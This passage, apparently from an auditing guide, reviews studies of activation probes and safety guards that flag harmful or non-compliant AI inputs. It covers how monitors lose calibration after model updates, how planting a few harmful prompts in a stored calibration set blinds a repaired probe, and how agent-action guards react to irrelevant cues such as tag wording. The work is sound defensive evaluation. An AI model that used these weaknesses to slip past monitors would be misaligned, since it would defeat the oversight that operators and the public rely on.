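With no labels the formula gives an error of 0.5, which is guessing. As D grows, the last term shrinks and the error approaches E(N). For true and false statements, the Qwen2.5 family and a probe that reads every layer, the constants are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. Each doubling of the model then cuts the lowest reachable error by about 14%. Putting these constants into the formulas gives the following AUROCs:

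| Model size | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 7 billion | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

These are predictions from the fit, which missed the measured errors by about 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. They show that a larger model can replace many labels. With 1,000 labels, moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters helps almost as much as collecting 9,000 more labels. Beyond 10,000 labels, the 7-billion-parameter model gains little from more.

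Wu and Wei fit the formulas on small models, calculate how many labels each option needs to reach a target error, and choose the option that needs less compute. In one case they had 10,000 labels, a 7-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.14, and a target of 0.13. The formulas predicted that this model would need 14,900 labels and that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 7,230. Measured as billions of parameters times labels, the compute was about 113,000 for the smaller model and 107,000 for the larger, and their measurements confirmed that the larger model needed less. Across 45 choices in which one option needed at least twice as much compute as the other, the formulas picked the option that needed less 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the best alternative rule.

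Their cost measure covers computing but not the price of labels, which is likely to matter more to an auditor. In the example, the auditor already has enough labels for the larger model, because labels for the same texts can be reused with any model. Staying with the smaller model means buying 4,900 more. At the invented price of ten cents each used earlier, that is $490, while the computing for either option costs less than a dollar. When the price of labels is included, moving to a larger model will often be the better choice, provided the auditor can choose the model. A developer who monitors a particular chatbot through its own activations can't switch to another model.

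The best choice of probe also depends on the number of labels. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the formulas predicted that a logistic probe on the last token would outperform the probe that reads every layer below 9,300 labels, and the measured crossover was at 9,100. Few audits will have that many labels, so it usually makes sense to start with the simpler last-token probe.

Wu and Wei tested trained probes, mostly on models without the later training that turns them into chatbots, so their constants don't apply directly to the Internal Compliance Score. With twenty labels, their probe on a 1-billion-parameter model was still at chance on the true-or-false task, whereas Sadhu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.939 on OmniCompliance with ten pairs. Model size also made little difference on OmniCompliance, where the AUROC was 0.952 at 1 billion parameters, 0.962 at 8 billion and 0.955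 at 70 billion. The most likely explanation is that OmniCompliance is easy, since even word counts separate its classes fairly well. An auditor with a harder task shouldn't expect ten pairs to be enough.

### Comparison with the model's own behaviour

A chatbot that refuses a request has in effect flagged it, so refusals can serve as a detector without adding anything to the model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, asked whether readouts of activations catch anything that refusals miss. They tested 38 readouts on 15 open models, using misleadingly worded requests. Some were harmful but came with a respectable justification, and others were harmless but contained an alarming word, as in a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

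A monitor can always catch more by flagging more, so Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused. The typical model refused 4.5% of them. They then counted the harmful requests that each detector caught:

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
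| Logistic probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| Text-embedding classifier with the same training examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard closely resembles the Internal Compliance Score. It measures whether a request's activations are more similar to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones, and combines the results from all layers. Measured at the end of the request, it did worse than refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none.

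Latent Guard did better just before the reply, but by then the model's decision on whether to refuse is largely settled. To test whether the readout just reflected that decision, Mishra and colleagues took requests that one model refused and another answered, and checked whether each model's readout score followed that model's decision. Their measure is 0 for a score unrelated to the model's decision and about 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Across all 38 readouts, only those that followed the model's decision clearly beat the refusals.

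Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help, so refusals were probably a stronger detector than the table suggests. Detection also varied widely by type of request. Refusals caught 65% of harmful requests in slang, dialect or similar rewordings, but only 5% of those with a persuasive justification. Most of the readouts caught more of the persuasive requests, so an operator who mainly faces these could still gain from a readout.

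The objection applies only partly to the Internal Compliance Score. Its cases describe what a company did and don't ask the model for anything harmful, so the model has nothing to refuse. The closest equivalent to a refusal is a verdict from the model, and the readout does well against that. Sadhu and colleagues had the 1-billion-parameter model give five verdicts per case and used the readout to choose among them. The chosen verdict was right 87% of the time, compared with 70% when they used the model's own probabilities to choose. At a 10% false-positive rate, the readout of this model caught 87% of violations, compared with 79% for an 8-billion-parameter judge.

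Both comparisons used familiar domains, where the readout had labelled examples and the models giving verdicts had none. Mishra and colleagues found that such tests provide little information. Every readout of activations had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on requests similar to the training data, and they differed only when the wording was misleading. Sadhu and colleagues found that paraphrasing hardly affected their readout, but paraphrasing a violation doesn't make it sound compliant.

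Some evidence also suggests that the readout responds to harmfulness in general. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, built without compliance labels, reached an AUROC of 0.863 on OmniCompliance. Part of that score comes from choosing the best-scoring layer, which raises even random directions well above 0.5. After correcting for this, Sadhu and colleagues attribute about 37% of their readout's advantage over random directions to general harmfulness and most of the rest to calibration on each domain.

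A score that copies the model's own judgement can still rank cases well, but it can't serve as an independent check on that model. To test a compliance readout as Mishra and colleagues tested harm monitors, an auditor would reword violations so that they sound compliant, ask the same model for a one-word verdict on each, and compare the readout with the verdicts at the same false-positive rate. This requires one more short model pass per case, but someone also has to write and label the reworded cases.

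## New data, thresholds and updated models

Most of the readout results so far come from tests on the same kind of text as the calibration pairs. An operator's traffic will include other kinds, and the operator will eventually replace the model that produces the activations. Either change can worsen a detector's ranking, or leave the ranking intact but make the old threshold wrong.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

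*Leave-one-distribution-out testing* measures how well a detector ranks cases from a source for which it has no labels. The auditor collects several labelled datasets, sets one aside, calibrates the detector on the others and tests it on the first. The auditor repeats this for every dataset and averages the results.

Sadhu and colleagues did this with eleven datasets: OmniCompliance, the finance, law and medicine parts of a benchmark called TRIDENT, and seven collections of safe and unsafe chatbot text. They compared the Internal Compliance Score with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, and with random directions. The random directions score above 0.5 because the best layer is chosen for them too. The table gives AUROCs, and its two middle rows are averages of the published scores.

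| Dataset left out | Readout | Bag of words | Random directions | Readout calibrated on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.538 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT (mean of 3) | 0.734 | 0.879 | 0.590 | 0.843 |
| Safety datasets (mean of 7) | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.546 | 0.833 |
| Mean of all eleven | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.557 | 0.849 |

The readout carries some signal over to new data, since it beats random directions by 0.17. But it scores 0.12 lower than calibration on the target, and on average it does no better than counting words.

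Sadhu and colleagues point out that the tie between the bag of words and the readout is an average, and that the readout leads by 0.26 on OmniCompliance. But the averages tie only because of that dataset. On the other ten, the bag of words averages 0.749 and the readout 0.723. OmniCompliance does have telltale vocabulary, since a bag-of-words classifier trained on it reaches 0.896, but the other datasets don't share that vocabulary. An auditor can't know in advance which detector will rank an unlabelled dataset better, and a bag of words takes so little compute that there is no reason not to run both.

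The readout also needed more labels than the advertised ten pairs. With ten pairs drawn from the whole pool, the mean AUROC was 0.556, no better than random directions. Ten pairs from each of the ten remaining datasets raised it to 0.707, and the full pool of roughly 2,900 labelled texts gave the 0.728 in the table. Larger models scored slightly higher, at 0.761 with 3 billion parameters and 0.758 with 8 billion.

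### Which datasets resemble each other

Leaving out one safety dataset still leaves six others in the calibration pool. In a harder test, Sadhu and colleagues withheld a whole family of datasets. Calibrated only on the four compliance datasets, the readout averaged an AUROC of 0.55 on the safety datasets. Calibrated only on the safety datasets, it averaged 0.48 on the compliance ones, including 0.29 on TRIDENT's finance part. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the readout ranks most pairs of cases in the wrong order. Reversing the sign would fix this, but the auditor can't know to do that without labels from the new data.

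Sadhu and colleagues conclude that an auditor should calibrate on the family to be monitored. Their own results suggest that the families are not what they seem. They also calibrated the readout on each dataset alone and tested it on every other. Averaged over the published scores, OmniCompliance behaves more like a safety dataset than like TRIDENT:

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
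| One safety dataset | OmniCompliance | 0.74 |
| OmniCompliance | Safety datasets | 0.64 |
| OmniCompliance | TRIDENT | 0.49 |
| One TRIDENT part | Other TRIDENT parts | 0.80 |

A readout can therefore transfer less well between two datasets about professional rules than between a regulatory dataset and a collection of toxic messages. The only way to find out how well it transfers is to label some cases from the new source and test it on them.

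Guards do better than the readout when the new data resemble their training data. On three collections of harmful and harmless prompts outside every calibration pool, the readout calibrated on safety data reached AUROCs of 0.767, 0.931 and 0.649, while WildGuard reached 0.972, 0.990 and 0.966. WildGuard may have been trained on similar prompts, but an operator who uses a guard for this purpose gets that advantage too.

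### Why averages may travel better than fitted boundaries

Trained probes did at least as well as the simple averages behind the Internal Compliance Score on familiar domains, but the ranking may change on unfamiliar data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared the two approaches on nine chat models and seven safety benchmarks. One detector measured whether a prompt's activations at each layer were closer to the average for safe prompts or for unsafe ones. The other fitted a boundary between the two classes at each layer. Both detectors then used a small trained classifier to combine the results across layers, so neither was entirely training-free.

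| Test | AUROC, class averages | AUROC, fitted boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| All seven benchmarks in both training and test data | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| One benchmark left out, mean of all seven | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| One benchmark left out, mean of the three hardest | 0.837 | 0.825 |

Sim and Park chose the three hardest benchmarks before comparing any methods. To explain the reversal, they measured how far apart the safe and unsafe scores were, relative to the spread within each class. On the training data, the fitted boundaries separated the classes more than twice as widely as the averages did. On the three hard benchmarks, the fitted boundaries kept only about 31% of their separation, while the averages kept about 95% of theirs. This is probably because fitting gives weight to anything that separates the training examples, including patterns found only in the training data. An average cannot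 single out such patterns, which would explain why it separates the training data less well but holds up better on other benchmarks.

The lead of 0.012 is small and may depend on a single benchmark. Sim and Park also tested a close variant of the Internal Compliance Score, which projects activations onto the difference between the class averages. It beat the fitted boundaries by 0.078 on ToxicChat and by 0.006 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but lost by 0.034 on BeaverTails. The evidence for using averages on new data is reasonable but not conclusive, so an auditor with a few hundred labels from the new source should compare both methods.

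### Setting the threshold again

A detector that still ranks new cases well may need only a new threshold. Sadhu and colleagues report that safety-trained guards caught 8 to 22% of the violations in OmniCompliance at the thresholds they shipped with, although the detailed results show 6% for two of them, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier. Latent Policy Guard, which takes a written policy, caught 79% without any adjustment.

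Setting a new threshold from labelled cases raised the F1 of four of these guards from between 0.09 and 0.27 to between 0.54 and 0.80. The best F1 was 0.80 with all the calibration data and 0.77 with ten pairs per domain. But half the test cases are violations, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. The recalibrated Llama Guard 3 (0.58) and HarmBench classifier (0.66) are still below that, because they ranked violations above other cases too unreliably for any threshold to help much.

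Recalibration can also make results worse. The LLM judge already had a sensible threshold and an F1 of 0.831. A threshold set from ten pairs lowered F1 to 0.748, and one set from all the data lowered it to 0.817. An auditor should therefore measure error rates at the existing threshold before replacing it.

The readout's threshold has the same weakness, although the readout's direction transfers well across OmniCompliance's twenty domains. When calibrated on one domain and tested on another, the direction averaged an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.952 within a domain. But a threshold that gave 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in another, and 26 to 31% or more in the worst 5% of domain pairs.

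Sadhu and colleagues also report false-positive rates of 77 to 94% when a transferred readout has to catch 95% of violations. This range again covers only the worst twentieth of domain pairs. The mean across all pairs was 34.7%.

The damage from a given false-positive rate depends on how common violations are. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 messages break a rule, and that the detector catches 95 of them. *Precision*, the share of flags that are right, is

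**precision = v × t / (v × t + (1 − v) × f)**

where

- v is the share of messages that break the rule
- t is the share of violations caught
- f is the false-positive rate

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Chosen for illustration | 495 | 16% |
| 16.4% | Readout within its own domain | 1,624 | 5.5% |
| 34.7% | Readout across domains, on average | 3,435 | 2.7% |
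| 77% | Readout across domains, lower end of the worst cases | 7,623 | 1.2% |

If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate, a reviewer reads 590 flagged messages to find 95 violations. If the rate is 77%, the reviewer reads 7,718 to find as many, and the share of violations is hardly higher than the 1% in a random sample. If half the messages broke the rule, as in most of these benchmarks, the first detector would have a precision of 95%. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to live traffic.

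Even the second row may overstate the readout's performance, because real traffic is mostly unrelated to any regulation. On everyday instructions from two public collections, the readout flagged 18% of harmless texts, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged 0.3% or less. The guards' cautious thresholds made them miss regulatory violations but are an advantage here. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, the readout flagged the fewest, at 33%, compared with 57% for Qwen3Guard and 75% for WildGuard. An operator therefore needs harmless examples from its own traffic to set a threshold.

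Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that no longer ranks cases reliably. When Zhang and colleagues tested their readouts for image-and-text requests on other benchmarks, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. An auditor who finds values like these needs new calibration data or a different detector.

### When the monitored model changes

Updating a model changes its activations, even on the same texts. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether recalibrating with ten pairs restores the readout on six versions of three chat models, fine-tuned on subjects such as medicine, code and finance. After recalibration, the AUROC was always within 0.007 of the original model's. As before, choosing the layer and the threshold took further labelled cases.

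The experiment shows that refitting works, but not that it was needed, because it includes no comparison with the old readout left unchanged. It also reports only AUROC, which can't show whether the old threshold would still have worked.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted a linear probe on one model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied both unchanged to the model's successor. They tested sixteen updates of public models, two of them also on a second dataset, for eighteen cases in total.

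AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the eighteen cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, when a chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of harmful prompts follow one centred on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless and 75% of harmful prompts. Now let an update change every score by the same amount:

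| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

The last row is close to what happened when version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1. The probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed this drop and kept the probe.

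Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores together accounted for most of the change in the false-positive rate. From these two numbers, they reproduced that change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had changed noticeably.

It is less certain how often operators will meet this problem. Nine of the ten large increases began with a base model, meaning a model without chat training, and few operators would swap such a model for a chat model under a running monitor. Of the eight updates between chat models, one raised the false-positive rate by a factor of 2.3, one was the Mistral update that halved detection, and the other six stayed within a factor of two. However, the old and new models both read plain text in all but one of the cases that began with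 a base model, and both read formatted conversations in the updates between chat models. Shire and Kim therefore can't say how much of the difference comes from the kind of update rather than the input format.

Even a small update to a chatbot can raise its monitor's false-positive rate. Twenty-five steps of fine-tuning on safety data raised the rate at the worst-affected layer to 21 times its target, while equally brief training on ordinary instructions raised it to 1.6 times. These were single training runs on one model, but they suggest that an update meant to make a chatbot safer can make its monitor less reliable.

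Shire and Kim tested logistic probes and a small neural network, and found much the same failure in both. Nobody has run this test on the Internal Compliance Score, but it is probably vulnerable too, because it also compares a projection of activations with a fixed threshold.

### Repairs that need no new labels

The simplest repair is to run a stored set of known harmless prompts through the updated model and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cases Shire and Kim tested, doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair doesn't restore lost detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the repair. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic and be protected from attackers. Replacing just ten of the 1,000 with well-chosen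 harmful prompts made the repaired probe miss almost all harmful prompts.

An operator without stored prompts can set the new threshold so that it flags the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful traffic stays constant, so it fails during a wave of abuse. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5% after the update, the new threshold rose to keep the flagged share the same, and the probe caught only 21 to 32% of harmful prompts. At 25%, it caught 4 to 7%.

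Two other repairs adjust the activations and keep the old threshold. One recalculates the mean and spread of every activation on the new model. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it came fairly close to the target false-positive rate, but with realistic traffic it produced 5 to 24 times that rate and was usually worse than doing nothing. The other learns a mapping from the new model's activations back to the old model's. It preserved the AUROC, which hadn't needed repair, but one form of the mapping missed the target false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and a second form did so in 13.

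Auditors can also detect the problem without repairing it. Shire and Kim compared two checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The first, which looked for large drops in AUROC, detected 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. The second check, which compared how many stored harmless prompts crossed the threshold before and after the update, detected 94% of those cases and correctly cleared 89% of the rest.

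### What to redo, and what it costs

The table lists the work needed after each kind of change. Computing costs are based on the earlier figures of $2.35 per GPU-hour, 32 milliseconds for a readout's forward pass and 45 milliseconds for a guard's verdict.

| Change | What to redo | Texts to run | Computing cost | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the monitored model | Reset the readout's threshold on stored harmless prompts | 1,000 | 2 cents | None |
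| The same, if ranking has also dropped | Refit the direction, layer and threshold | 420 | 1 cent | None, if the labelled cases are stored |
| New version of a guard | Repeat the whole test, including the threshold | 3,000 | 9 cents | None |
| New domain or kind of traffic | Test the ranking and set a new threshold | 1,000 or more | 2 cents or more | 1,000 or more |

The auditor should reset the threshold before trying to refit the probe, because refitting gains little when the probe still ranks violations above harmless prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting the probe on the new model typically improved AUROC by about 0.002. The auditor should also run stored violations through the updated model, since testing only harmless prompts can't reveal a loss of detection like the one in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

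The table is for a detector that judges prompts. If the detector judges the chatbot's replies instead, each update also requires a freshly labelled sample. At an invented price of ten cents a label, labelling 1,000 replies costs $100.

A new domain requires the same budget, and ten pairs are not enough. They include only ten compliant cases, so the lowest nonzero false-positive rate an auditor can observe is 10%. The auditor therefore can't show whether a threshold meets a target of 5%, let alone 1%.

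## Testing whether a detector applies the rule it is given

A detector can rank cases well and have a carefully set threshold, yet still return the same verdicts whatever rule it receives. The simplest test for this rule blindness is to delete the rule. In the earlier retention example, a guard that correctly flagged the company under the ninety-day rule may still flag it when the input contains no limit. Most of the evidence below comes from experiments by Sadhu and colleagues.

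This outcome is unavoidable for fixed-taxonomy guards. It matters more for readouts, judges and policy-conditioned guards, which do receive the rule.

### Deleting, shuffling and replacing the rule

Sadhu and colleagues first tested the Internal Compliance Score on OmniCompliance's twenty domains, refitting it under each of their five input conditions.

| Text the readout received | AUROC |
|---|---|
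| Scenario with its own rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with another case's rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

Removing or replacing the rule raised the AUROC by about 0.003, with no statistically significant drop in any domain. Removing the scenario lowered the AUROC by 0.389, with significant drops in 19 of the 20 domains. Deleting the rule also made no significant difference in two larger Llama models. In two Qwen models, it caused significant drops in two domains, but the average AUROC fell by less than 0.004. The result also held on TRIDENT, where the rules come from the professional codes of financial analysts, lawyers and doctors.

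This is weaker evidence about the detector than it first appears, because in OmniCompliance the scenario alone nearly determines the label. Even a bag-of-words classifier improves from 0.896 to 0.931 when the rule is removed. Refitting also let the readout adapt to whatever was missing. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can do well on this benchmark without the rule, but not whether it would use the rule if the answer depended on it.

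Deleting the rule can also change a score for reasons unrelated to what the rule says. Sadhu and colleagues ran Latent Policy Guard on 543 conversations from the DynaBench benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case and 0.913 with no policy. The guard accepts only 1,024 tokens, so a long policy pushes part of the conversation out of its input. An auditor can avoid this by replacing the rule with another of the same length instead of deleting it.

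### Why it isn't enough to change only the rule

A stricter test is to keep the scenario and change the rule so that the correct verdict changes too. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 208 such pairs. Each pair presents the same scenario once with a permissive rule, which it satisfies, and once with a prohibitive rule, which it violates.

The Internal Compliance Score, calibrated on OmniCompliance as before, had an AUROC of 0.502 on these pairs, which is about chance. A logistic probe fitted on the pairs themselves reached 0.874 with the same model's activations and 0.943 with those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These results do not necessarily mean that the activations contain what a detector needs to apply a rule and that the score failed only because it used the wrong direction in them.

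The design doesn't support that conclusion. Every case with a permissive rule is labeled "compliant", and every case with a prohibitive rule is labeled "violation". A probe can therefore get every case right by learning to distinguish "may keep" from "must delete", without using the scenario. Sadhu and colleagues matched the rules for length and tried to remove telltale wording, but simple cues in the rule text still gave an AUROC of 0.71.

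The same problem affects their only test of commercial judges. On these pairs, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had within-pair accuracies between 0.23 and 0.59, compared with 0.865 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. A judge that responds to the tone of the rule can score well here, so these figures don't show which judge applies rules best.

### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

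Sadhu and colleagues solved this by pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In an invented version of the retention example, Rule A requires a company to delete customers' data within 90 days and employees' data within 730 days. Rule B swaps the two limits. In one scenario the company has kept a customer's data for 400 days, and in the other an employee's.

| | Customer's data, 400 days | Employee's data, 400 days |
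|---|---|---|
| Rule A: customers 90 days, employees 730 | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B: customers 730 days, employees 90 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither predicts the verdict by itself. To get all four cells right, a detector has to identify whose data the company kept, find the limit for that group and compare it with 400.

Adding up separate impressions of the rule and the scenario doesn't work either. Suppose a detector gives each rule a score for strictness (r) and each scenario a score for how bad it sounds (s), and flags a case when the sum exceeds a threshold T. To flag both violations it needs

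**r(A) + s(customer) > T** and **r(B) + s(employee) > T**

To pass both compliant cases it needs

**r(A) + s(employee) < T** and **r(B) + s(customer) < T**

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four scores must be greater than 2T, and adding the other two shows that it must be less than 2T. It can't be both, so a detector of this kind always gets at least one cell wrong.

The benchmark has 200 templates of four cases each, across eight regulatory domains. For example, one template sets different limits for dormant retail and institutional bank accounts. A program computes every label by comparing numbers, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. A manual check of 45 templates found small language errors in four and no other problems.

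Besides AUROC, Sadhu and colleagues report the share of templates on which a detector gets all four cells right. Independent guesses would get all four right on one template in sixteen, or 6.25%. A detector that ignores the rule gives both cells in a column the same verdict, so it gets exactly two cells right on each template and scores 0%. A score below 6.25% is therefore consistent with a detector that gives stable verdicts but ignores the rule.

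| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge, one-word verdict | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Best probe fitted on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Same judge with written reasoning, 40 templates | 0.849 | 74.4% |

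The probes fitted on the crossed cases had the best chance of success among the fast detectors, because they could learn from the same kind of case they faced in the test. Comparing them with the probes fitted on the earlier pairs shows how misleading the pairs were:

| Probe | AUROC on pairs that change only the rule | AUROC on crossed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Llama (1 billion parameters) | 0.874 | 0.507 |
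| Logistic, Llama (8 billion) | 0.943 | 0.616 |
| Small neural network, Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.911 | 0.670 |

Some of the drop may come from the arithmetic, since the crossed cases require comparing numbers and the pairs may not. The two larger models do better than the smallest, and the Qwen3 probe's 11.0% is clearly above guessing (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 16.1%). Larger models' activations may therefore contain more information about how a rule applies to a scenario. No detector in the table uses a model above 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show that every fast detector must fail. Every template also depends on a numerical limit, and a detector might do better with non-numerical rules about consent or purpose.

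### How much the reasoning judge shows

The judge's improvement from 0.0% to 74.4% is the study's most striking result, but it comes from a small test. Sadhu and colleagues ran the judge with written reasoning on only 40 of the 200 templates, using one prompt and one random seed. One template was probably left out of the count, because 74.4% and the published confidence interval of 58.9 to 85.4% both match 29 out of 39, and no whole number out of 40 gives 74.4%. If that template counted as a failure, the share would be 72.5%.

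The two versions of the judge also used unequal amounts of computation, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of extra computation in general. In their abstract, Sadhu and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with escaping rule blindness, but the data support only the narrower claim in the body of the paper, that the benchmark is solvable.

A larger test of all 800 cases would take about 4.9 GPU-hours and cost only about $11.50, assuming the 22 seconds per case that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needed in earlier timings. An auditor could repeat it with several prompts and seeds. The most useful guards to add would be gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian 4.1, two policy-conditioned guards that don't appear in the published results.

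### A guard that cites the right clause

Latent Policy Guard is the most informative failure in the table, because its designers built it to follow whatever policy it receives. It also outputs the position of the clause it considers violated, which allows a more detailed test. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violating cases from the crossed benchmark, each with the violated rule and four unrelated policies. The guard flagged 182 of them. They then changed the list of policies:

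| Change to the list | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | Yes | 44.5% |
| Replace the violated rule with its reverse | Yes | 7.1% |
| Put the same policies in a different order | No | 7.5% |
| Add more unrelated policies | No | 2.7% |

When the violated rule was in the list, the guard cited the rule's position correctly in 91 to 95% of cases. But when Sadhu and colleagues reversed the rule so that the conduct complied, the guard changed only 13 of its 182 verdicts. Reordering the policies, which should have made no difference, had about as much effect as reversing the rule.

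Removing the rule had a much larger effect than reversing it. The guard apparently responds to whether the list contains a clause on the right subject, and hardly at all to what that clause permits. A correct citation is therefore not evidence that the guard applied the clause, which matters to operators who keep the cited clauses as a record for a regulator.

Sadhu and colleagues, who made Latent Policy Guard, found a similar weakness in two other guards. When they removed the violated policy from the list, one guard changed its verdict to "safe" in only 64% of cases and the other in only 36%.

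### Edits that should leave the verdict unchanged

Reversing a rule should change the detector's verdict. A complementary test changes something irrelevant and checks that the verdict stays the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, developed this test for guards that supervise AI agents. These guards decide whether to allow or block an agent's next action, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

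Their audit has three levels:

1. *The cue predicts the labels.* A simple rule that receives only the cue, such as the length of a command, tries to reproduce the reference labels.
2. *The cue goes together with the verdicts.* The auditor compares how often the guard blocks similar cases with and without the cue.
3. *Changing the cue changes the verdicts.* The auditor edits the cue, leaves the action alone and runs the guard on both versions.

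Only the last level is evidence that the guard depends on the cue. In LinuxArena, a collection of records of agents working on computer systems, average command length separated attacks from honest work with an AUROC of 0.910. This is a property of the collection and doesn't show whether any guard relies on length. Within groups of records with similar command lengths, the scores of LinuxArena's own monitor still separated attacks from honest work, which suggests that the monitor did more than measure length.

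The cue at the second level was a tag that marks text from outside sources in records derived from the AgentDojo benchmark. Among actions labelled safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of those whose history contained the tag and 0.4% of the others. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 10.5 percentage points. But records with the tag also differ from the others in their requests, histories and actions, and any of these could have caused the extra blocking.

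For the third level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 records containing the tag, half labelled safe and half unsafe. They did this before running any guard on edited text, so they couldn't pick records that gave interesting results. They reworded the tag in one version of each record, replaced the names of the agent's tools with meaningless codes in another, and made both changes in a third.

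Another edit, a placebo, changed only the spacing of the data format around the text. If a guard's verdicts change as often after the placebo as after the real edit, the auditor has no reason to attribute the changes to the cue. The test of Latent Policy Guard used the order of the policies in much the same way.

Commercial models add another difficulty, because they can return different verdicts on identical inputs. Suppose a guard blocks a borderline action half the time. Two identical calls will then disagree half the time, and an auditor who makes one call before an edit and one after will see changes that the edit didn't cause. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran each of the five versions (the original, the three edits and the placebo) three times, which made 960 calls per model. They mixed the versions together in the schedule, so that any drift in the service would affect all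 of them. Their measure of an edit's effect is

**Δ = average over records of (share of calls blocked after the edit − share blocked before)**

The results for the two commercial models, in percentage points, were:

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded tag | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Meaningless tool names | +11.5 | +1.0 |
| Placebo | −1.6 | +1.0 |

Subtracting the placebo leaves effects of −6.8 and +13.0 points for Haiku, and the 95% ranges for both exclude zero. Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version, so the edits affected only its false alarms. Its accuracy against the benchmark's labels rose from 73.4% to 81.8% with the reworded tag and fell to 62.0% with the meaningless tool names. Changing how a benchmark writes down the same actions can therefore change a guard's measured accuracy by almost 20 points.

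The second level isn't enough, because Luna blocked tagged actions more often in the original records, but rewording the tag had no measurable effect on its verdicts. TS-Guard, an open guard for agents that always gives the same verdict on the same input, changed its verdict on 3 of the 64 records. Sensitivity to a cue therefore depends on the guard and its configuration, so an auditor has to test each guard separately. This is affordable for a set of this size, since the 960 calls cost $3.41 for Haiku and $0.48 for Luna.

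The evidence for Haiku is real but limited. The fall in blocking after the tag was reworded comes from six of the 64 records, and the records aren't a random sample of the benchmark. The new tag also made it clearer that the text came from an untrusted source, which a guard might legitimately take into account. Nobody did a blind check of whether the edits preserved the correct verdict.

### Screening cues before paying for edits

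The cost of even cheap model calls adds up when an auditor tests hundreds of possible cues on many guards. A two-stage audit first looks for cues that predict the labels, which needs only the data and an ordinary computer, and then uses model calls to test the few that remain.

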